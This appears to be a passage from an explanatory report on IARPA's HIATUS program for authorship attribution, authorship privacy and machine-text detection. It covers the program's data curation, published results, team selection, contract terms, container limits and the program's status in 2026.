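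The hired writers submitted Word files, while the background documents came from web pages and forum archives. IARPA warns that the spacing left after conversion may reveal a document's original format. Because every document a system must find was commissioned, a system that learned to spot converted Word files could rule out most of the other documents without recognising anyone's style. The guide therefore suggests standardising the spacing. The laboratory also removed documents that an automatic filter rated too hateful, sexual or violent, or too concerned with self-harm. That is reasonable for a public dataset, but texts from traffickers or hostile propagandists might well fail the same filter.

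Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that the cross-genre problem was still far from solved in 2025. Their best system reached an S@8 of 48.3% on the Phase 1 set, against a program target of 85%. This was not a formal failure, because the official score came from hidden data with a different mix of documents. The same system reached 68.4% on the medium-length English set from Phase 2, which had a median length of 206 words.

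The Phase 2 searches covered about 7,400 candidates, compared with more than 31,000 in Phase 1, and each hired author had written about 17 documents instead of seven or eight. Both changes raise S@8 whatever the length of the texts, so the scores don't show that shorter texts are easier. The genres also changed, to pet forums, stories about work, product reviews, obituaries and film reviews.

Less is public about the other languages. IARPA's *hrs foreground data description*, a list of the development collections, includes Arabic, with a note that nobody had yet collected the commissioned Arabic documents.

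### Machine authors

IARPA required the feature space to separate human from machine documents, as well as one author from another. IARPA also treated each text-generation model as an author, so a system had to match a model's documents across genres. The testers planned to fine-tune these models on the target collections so that, for example, a machine-written board game review would read like the others on the site.

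A system can separate machine-written text from human writing by using traits that many models share. Recognising one model as a single author is a different problem, because the system has to find what stays the same after testers have trained that model on reviews in one case and on instructions in another. The announcement has no numerical target for separating machine text from human text, although GSA now lists detecting machine-written text among the purposes for which agencies can request HIATUS technology.

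The program needed a detector even to collect its human data. The earthquake story from the earlier example must date from February 2023 or later, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and a hired writer could easily have used it. Staff rejected submissions that looked machine-written or plagiarised. A detector from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then scored the rest, and the laboratory in Maryland dropped any document that scored 0.8 or more. This probably removed some human writing that resembles a machine's. Without it, human and machine texts are easier to separate in the data than in real life.

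In April 2026, Man, Pham and colleagues published *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, which HIATUS partly funded. They tried to solve both attribution and machine-text detection with one representation of style. They first trained a model on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors to represent texts as points, with texts by the same author close together. They then added a second model for content, and a text generator that had to rebuild each document from its style point and content point together. Because the content point can supply the subject, there is less need for the style point to include it.

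The generator had another job. Given two style points, it had to judge whether one author wrote both texts and explain why, and it did the same for content. The whole system learned by reducing this sum:

loss = R + 0.1 × K(style) + 0.1 × K(content) + 0.5 × D

R is the error in rebuilding the document and D is the error in the judgements and explanations. Each K is a penalty that grows as the points depart from a standard bell-shaped distribution, and it limits how much information a point can carry.

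On the five Phase 1 collections, the system found an average of 72.2% of the right matches in its top eight results, compared with 44.8% for the best earlier method tested. The average fell to 58.3% when one shared model replaced the separate models for style and content, which is good evidence that separating them helps. Results ranged from 54.3% on literature posts to 89.2% on board game reviews. Man and colleagues scored each collection separately, so these figures are not comparable with the mixed cross-genre result of 48.3%.

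The explanations are less convincing. The system learned to explain its attributions from examples that another language model wrote. In the one case that Man and colleagues print, the system correctly attributes two recipe reviews to one author, partly because both end with a note that begins "Made for". Such notes could just as well be a custom of the recipe site.

The tests on machine text used M4, a 2023 benchmark of human and machine writing. The system compares a document with a few texts known to come from a particular model. The score covers only false-alarm rates below 1%, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The system scored 65.7 with one known text, 93.5 with five and 98.5 with ten. When it had to handle several models at once, it scored 62.0, 87.4 and 94.7. An earlier method reached 97.5 and 94.2 on the same two tests with ten texts, so separating style from content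 helped much less here than it did with human authors. The approach also assumes that an analyst has ten samples from the right model.

Current general-purpose models don't need samples. Desai and colleagues gave them single documents and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English, which matches a leading commercial detector. On a smaller set of texts, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose during HIATUS from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026.

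Text of mixed authorship remains harder to classify. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or reworked the prose, Fable 5.2 classified the prose correctly in 81% of cases. Some of those texts had only light edits, so the correct label depends partly on how the categories are defined. The output of an automatic HIATUS privacy system is also mixed, because a machine has reworded a person's text. A detector that improves on such cases could reveal that someone has disguised a document, even if no attribution system can name the author.

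## How were the teams chosen and managed, and what became of the plan?

IARPA took nine months to choose the HIATUS teams. Its *Proposer's Day Announcement* (2021), dated 23 December, invited possible bidders to an online briefing on 19 January 2022. The formal call for proposals followed on 25 February, with a deadline of 18 April. ODNI announced the winners on 27 September.

At the briefing, IARPA asked for comments on its draft plan and encouraged organisations to find partners. Fourteen of them gave five-minute talks, including Amazon, Johns Hopkins University and ALIAS Technology, whose speaker was the forensic linguist Carole Chaski. None of the 14 led a winning team, although some may have joined one as subcontractors.

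IARPA then answered 46 written questions, four on 11 March and the rest on 4 April, when it also issued Amendment 001, a revised version of the call. Most of the revisions were clerical, but one made explicit that systems would have to match a bilingual author's texts across languages. The deadline did not change, so bidders had two weeks to work this requirement into their proposals.

IARPA did not add its ban on giving everyone the same anonymous style, so a bidder who skipped the March answers could have missed it.

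### Who could bid

IARPA required every proposal to cover all three task areas in all three phases. This suited a design in which attribution and privacy shared one representation of style. However, a laboratory that had only a rewriting method had to join a larger team or stay out. Each team also needed a lead system integrator, a person responsible for making the parts work together. IARPA expected key staff to give the program more than a quarter of their time.

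The prime contractor, which holds the contract and leads the team, had to be a US organisation. Foreign organisations could join as subcontractors if they complied with export controls and security rules. One bidder asked IARPA to simplify this for partners from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. IARPA would not commit to that, but foreign partners still joined. Charles River Analytics' HIATUS project page, *AUTHOR*, lists the Aston Institute for Forensic Linguistics, in England, as a team member.

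Government agencies, national laboratories and university laboratories with special ties to the government could not bid or join a team, because those ties can give them privileged information. The program's three test laboratories all belong to this group, so the rule also helped separate the people who built the systems from those who scored them.

For the same reason, firms that gave IARPA technical or advisory support generally could not become performers. Bidders had to declare such conflicts of interest in their proposals, but IARPA would not rule on any conflict beforehand. Two weeks before the deadline, its call still listed the testing organisations as "to be determined".

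Universities also had to supply a letter acknowledging the contract, signed by a president, provost or similar officer. Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence work, allows agencies to contract with a university only if its officials consent. IARPA would not negotiate with a team until every US university on it had supplied the letter.

IARPA also excluded proposals that merely combined existing software. One bidder asked about an algorithm that the company FLINT was building to catch students who submit purchased essays. The algorithm used linguistic features that the forensic linguist Robert Leonard had identified and presented in murder trials. IARPA replied that it does not generally fund incremental improvements, though it encouraged teams to work with forensic linguists.

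### How IARPA chose the winners

Bidders first submitted a technical proposal of up to 30 pages with estimated costs. A panel of government reviewers, led by the program manager, Timothy McKinnon, judged it on five criteria, in descending order of importance:

1. scientific and technical merit
2. effectiveness of the work plan
3. relevance to IARPA's mission and the program's goal
4. experience and expertise
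5. realism of the proposed staff and resources

The panel judged each proposal on its own rather than against the others, because IARPA had let bidders choose their own methods and they were not all offering to do the same work. McKinnon then recommended each proposal as selectable, selectable with modification or not selectable, and another IARPA official made the final decision. Outside experts could advise, but only government staff could recommend or decide.

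Budget decisions involved some comparison between proposals. The availability of funds counted as much as the five technical criteria combined, and in weighing it IARPA could consider whether a proposal broadened the range of approaches. Two strong proposals based on the same idea could therefore both be selectable without both receiving contracts. Variety was especially useful in HIATUS because each team's privacy system had to withstand the other teams' attribution systems.

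IARPA asked for a full cost proposal only after selecting a bid. It also warned bidders not to offer safe ideas or junior staff to look cheaper.

The six winning teams together included more than 20 organisations:

| Prime contractor | Known project name and partners | On IARPA's list in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charles River Analytics | AUTHOR, with Aston, Illinois Institute of Technology, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Howard Brain Sciences Foundation | no |
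| Leidos | Indiana University | no |
| Raytheon BBN | ALERT, with the University of Oregon | yes |
| SRI International | – | no |
| University of Pennsylvania | – | yes |
| University of Southern California | – | yes |

The testers were Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security.

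### How IARPA kept control

Phase 1 was the base contract, and Phases 2 and 3 were options that only the government could exercise. IARPA would base that decision on a team's performance, the program's goals, the available money and its own priorities. It could therefore drop a team that had met every target or keep one that had missed some. IARPA expected to award mainly cost-type contracts, under which the government pays a contractor's allowable costs, and the options gave it regular chances to stop paying for work that was going badly.

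Each phase had three scored milestones, one for each task area. In the original plan for Phase 1, teams would get their scores for the feature space (TA1) in month 7, for attribution (TA2) in month 14 and for privacy (TA3) in month 17. The phase ended in month 18, so IARPA would have had the feature space scores for almost a year before Phase 2 was due to start, but the privacy scores for only about a month. The timetable made it easier to judge a team on attribution than on privacy.

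Between milestones, teams sent monthly technical and financial reports and spoke to McKinnon by teleconference. Government staff planned to visit each team about twice a year. The teams would demonstrate their systems to government agencies at a two-day meeting each year. Every team saw the others' scores. Teams had to hand over their current data collections at each milestone, before the collections were pooled at the end of the phase.

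IARPA sought broader government rights to the results as planning progressed. In the January slides, it asked for at least "government purpose rights", which would let the government use and share the work for its own purposes but not commercially. In the final call, it asked for unlimited rights in everything the teams delivered, though bidders could propose less if they justified it. Unlimited rights allow the government to modify the software, give it to anyone and use it for any purpose. The contractors could still own and sell what they had made. These rights would cover GSA's later offer of the software.

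Teams were largely free to publish. IARPA expected the research to be unclassified and normally asked only for a courtesy copy five business days before release, although it could require approval for anything that might reveal sensitive intelligence information. Teams had to place accepted papers in a public repository, along with the data behind them where possible. However, IARPA classed the work as applied research and told prime contractors not to assume that the fundamental research exemption from export controls applied to them. A university could therefore need a licence before a foreign colleague worked on controlled software, even if it could publish its findings freely.

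Because of this openness, one team published an unusually direct statement of what it thought its software was for. *Scaling Up Authorship Attribution* (Striebel, Edikala and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Leidos and Indiana University built for HIATUS. The contractors, not IARPA, present the system as a way to detect foreign operatives who imitate local writing to influence a population, and add that it "should also allow distribution of information without revealing the source". That information could be a dissident's leaflet or, since the passage is about information warfare, a government's own messages.

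### Software that had to run without its makers

Teams delivered their software in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, so the testers could run the hidden tests without an expert to operate each system. The testers could also retrain the models, and IARPA could ask for the source code so that an agency could adapt the software to its own computers.

Striebel and colleagues report the limits their team faced. A container could be no larger than 50 gigabytes and could not connect to any outside network. It had to finish each evaluation within 12 hours, or the testers recorded no score.

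The time limit conflicted with the program's goal of producing readable evidence. The team wanted to use frame semantics, a way of describing the situations that words evoke. In "John suffered an injury", the labelling software marks "suffered" as a catastrophe, John as the person affected and the injury as the undesirable event. A linguist can read these labels, and a writer would find it harder to disguise a habit at this level than a preference for certain words. But the software processed only about five sentences a second. The team estimated that including it would make the whole system take about 96 hours, eight times as long as the rules allowed.

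The team divided the work among several graphics processors and made the software consider fewer alternative analyses of each sentence. They tested the changes on Reddit comments by 400 authors:

| Setting | Running time (seconds) | Score for the top eight results |
|---|---|---|
| Original, five alternatives | 1,457 | 0.231 |
| Several processors, five alternatives | 462 | 0.231 |
| Several processors, three alternatives | 368 | 0.255 |
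| Several processors, one alternative | 175 | 0.240 |

If the official test sped up by the same amount, three alternatives would cut the time from 96 hours to about 24, and only the fastest setting, at about 11.5 hours, would meet the limit. In a separate test, that setting reduced the share of frame-evoking words that the software identified correctly from 71% to 50%.

Attribution did not get worse, however. Striebel and colleagues suggest that the frames may not matter much, or that other parts of the frame analysis made up for the loss. They give no result for the system without frames, so the experiment shows that the team could make the feature fast enough but not that it was worth including. The longest document in their tests was only 350 words, and they acknowledge that they could not be sure how well the system would work on longer ones.

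The ban on network connections has become more restrictive since then. The strongest commercial models that Desai and colleagues tested run on their developers' servers, so a HIATUS system could not use them during a test. Teams could use smaller models that fit inside the container. Sung and colleagues, at BBN, built their system on one with seven billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The restriction makes sense for agencies that cannot send sensitive documents to a company, but it also means that HIATUS scores may be well below the best that AI could do at the time.

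### What changed

IARPA originally planned for HIATUS to run for 42 months, from about 30 September 2022 to 29 March 2026. It later lengthened Phase 1 from 18 months to 21, bringing the total to 45. IARPA gave the longer figure in its fact sheet of 8 March 2024, a few weeks before Phase 1 was originally due to end.

The change may be much older. IARPA's web page for the program gives the 45-month duration in a passage that still says HIATUS "begins in late 2022", so the passage probably dates from around the launch. If so, the extra three months were planned from the start and were not a response to delays. IARPA gives no reason for the change in either document.

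The number of teams also fell. The March 2024 fact sheet lists all six prime contractors, but a copy of the web page archived on 1 January 2026 lists only Raytheon BBN, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. The cut most likely came at the end of Phase 1 or Phase 2, which would have been mid-2024 or mid-2025 on the longer schedule. IARPA does not appear to have announced or explained it.

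The three missing teams may have had the lowest scores, but IARPA could also decline an option because money was short or its priorities had changed, and a contractor may have had its own reasons to leave. Charles River still has its project page online and does not state there whether the work has ended.

Cutting the program from six teams to three narrowed the privacy test, whatever the reason for the cut. Each privacy system could then face two rival attribution systems instead of five, which reduced the possible pairings from 30 to six. A disguise that defeats two attribution systems may exploit a weakness they happen to share, which testing against more systems would be more likely to reveal. Fewer teams could also contribute to the pooled data.

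### Where the program stood in 2026

A 45-month program starting on the planned date would have ended in June 2026. IARPA does not appear to have announced that the program was completed or extended.

Researchers have continued to credit HIATUS in their papers, but papers often appear months after the work behind them, so these acknowledgements do not prove that any contract was still active. *Quantifying Misattribution Unfairness in Authorship Attribution* (2025), from June of that year, acknowledges Pennsylvania's contract. Man and colleagues acknowledged BBN's contract in April 2026, and Sung and colleagues did so in October. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), also from October, credits the University of Southern California's contract with supporting one of its authors, Xiang Ren, but the paper is about the inner workings of language models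 and names other funders for Ren's research too.

Phase 2 produced an English development set, on which Agarwal and colleagues tested their system in 2025. There is less public evidence of Phase 3. Sung and colleagues studied documents with several authors, which is a Phase 3 problem, but they built their HIATUS examples from Phase 1 texts.

IARPA does not appear to have published the value of the contracts or the names of the surprise languages. Arabic is a plausible candidate because it appears in IARPA's list of development collections, but this does not establish that the testers used it in an official evaluation.

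The official scores matter more, and they do not appear to be public either. IARPA set numerical targets and planned to share the hidden-test results with every team and interested agencies. Without those results, an outsider cannot tell whether any team met any target. The teams' published figures are no substitute, because they come from development data or other collections and often use different measures.

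There is also little information about who ran the program and who received its software. The January 2026 copy of the web page still listed McKinnon as manager, four years after the briefing for bidders, but IARPA's managers serve limited terms and he may have left since. GSA does not say which agencies have received the program's products or how they use them.

IARPA was changing by then. In April, IARPA (2026) announced five new AI-focused research efforts in line with "ODNI 2.0", Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard's plan to deliver technology to intelligence agencies faster. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that IARPA's director, Russell Miller, wanted to draw more on commercial innovation. This emphasis differs from that of HIATUS, for which IARPA turned away proposals that only integrated existing software. Neither account connects the new approach to the smaller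 number of HIATUS teams or to the program's end date.
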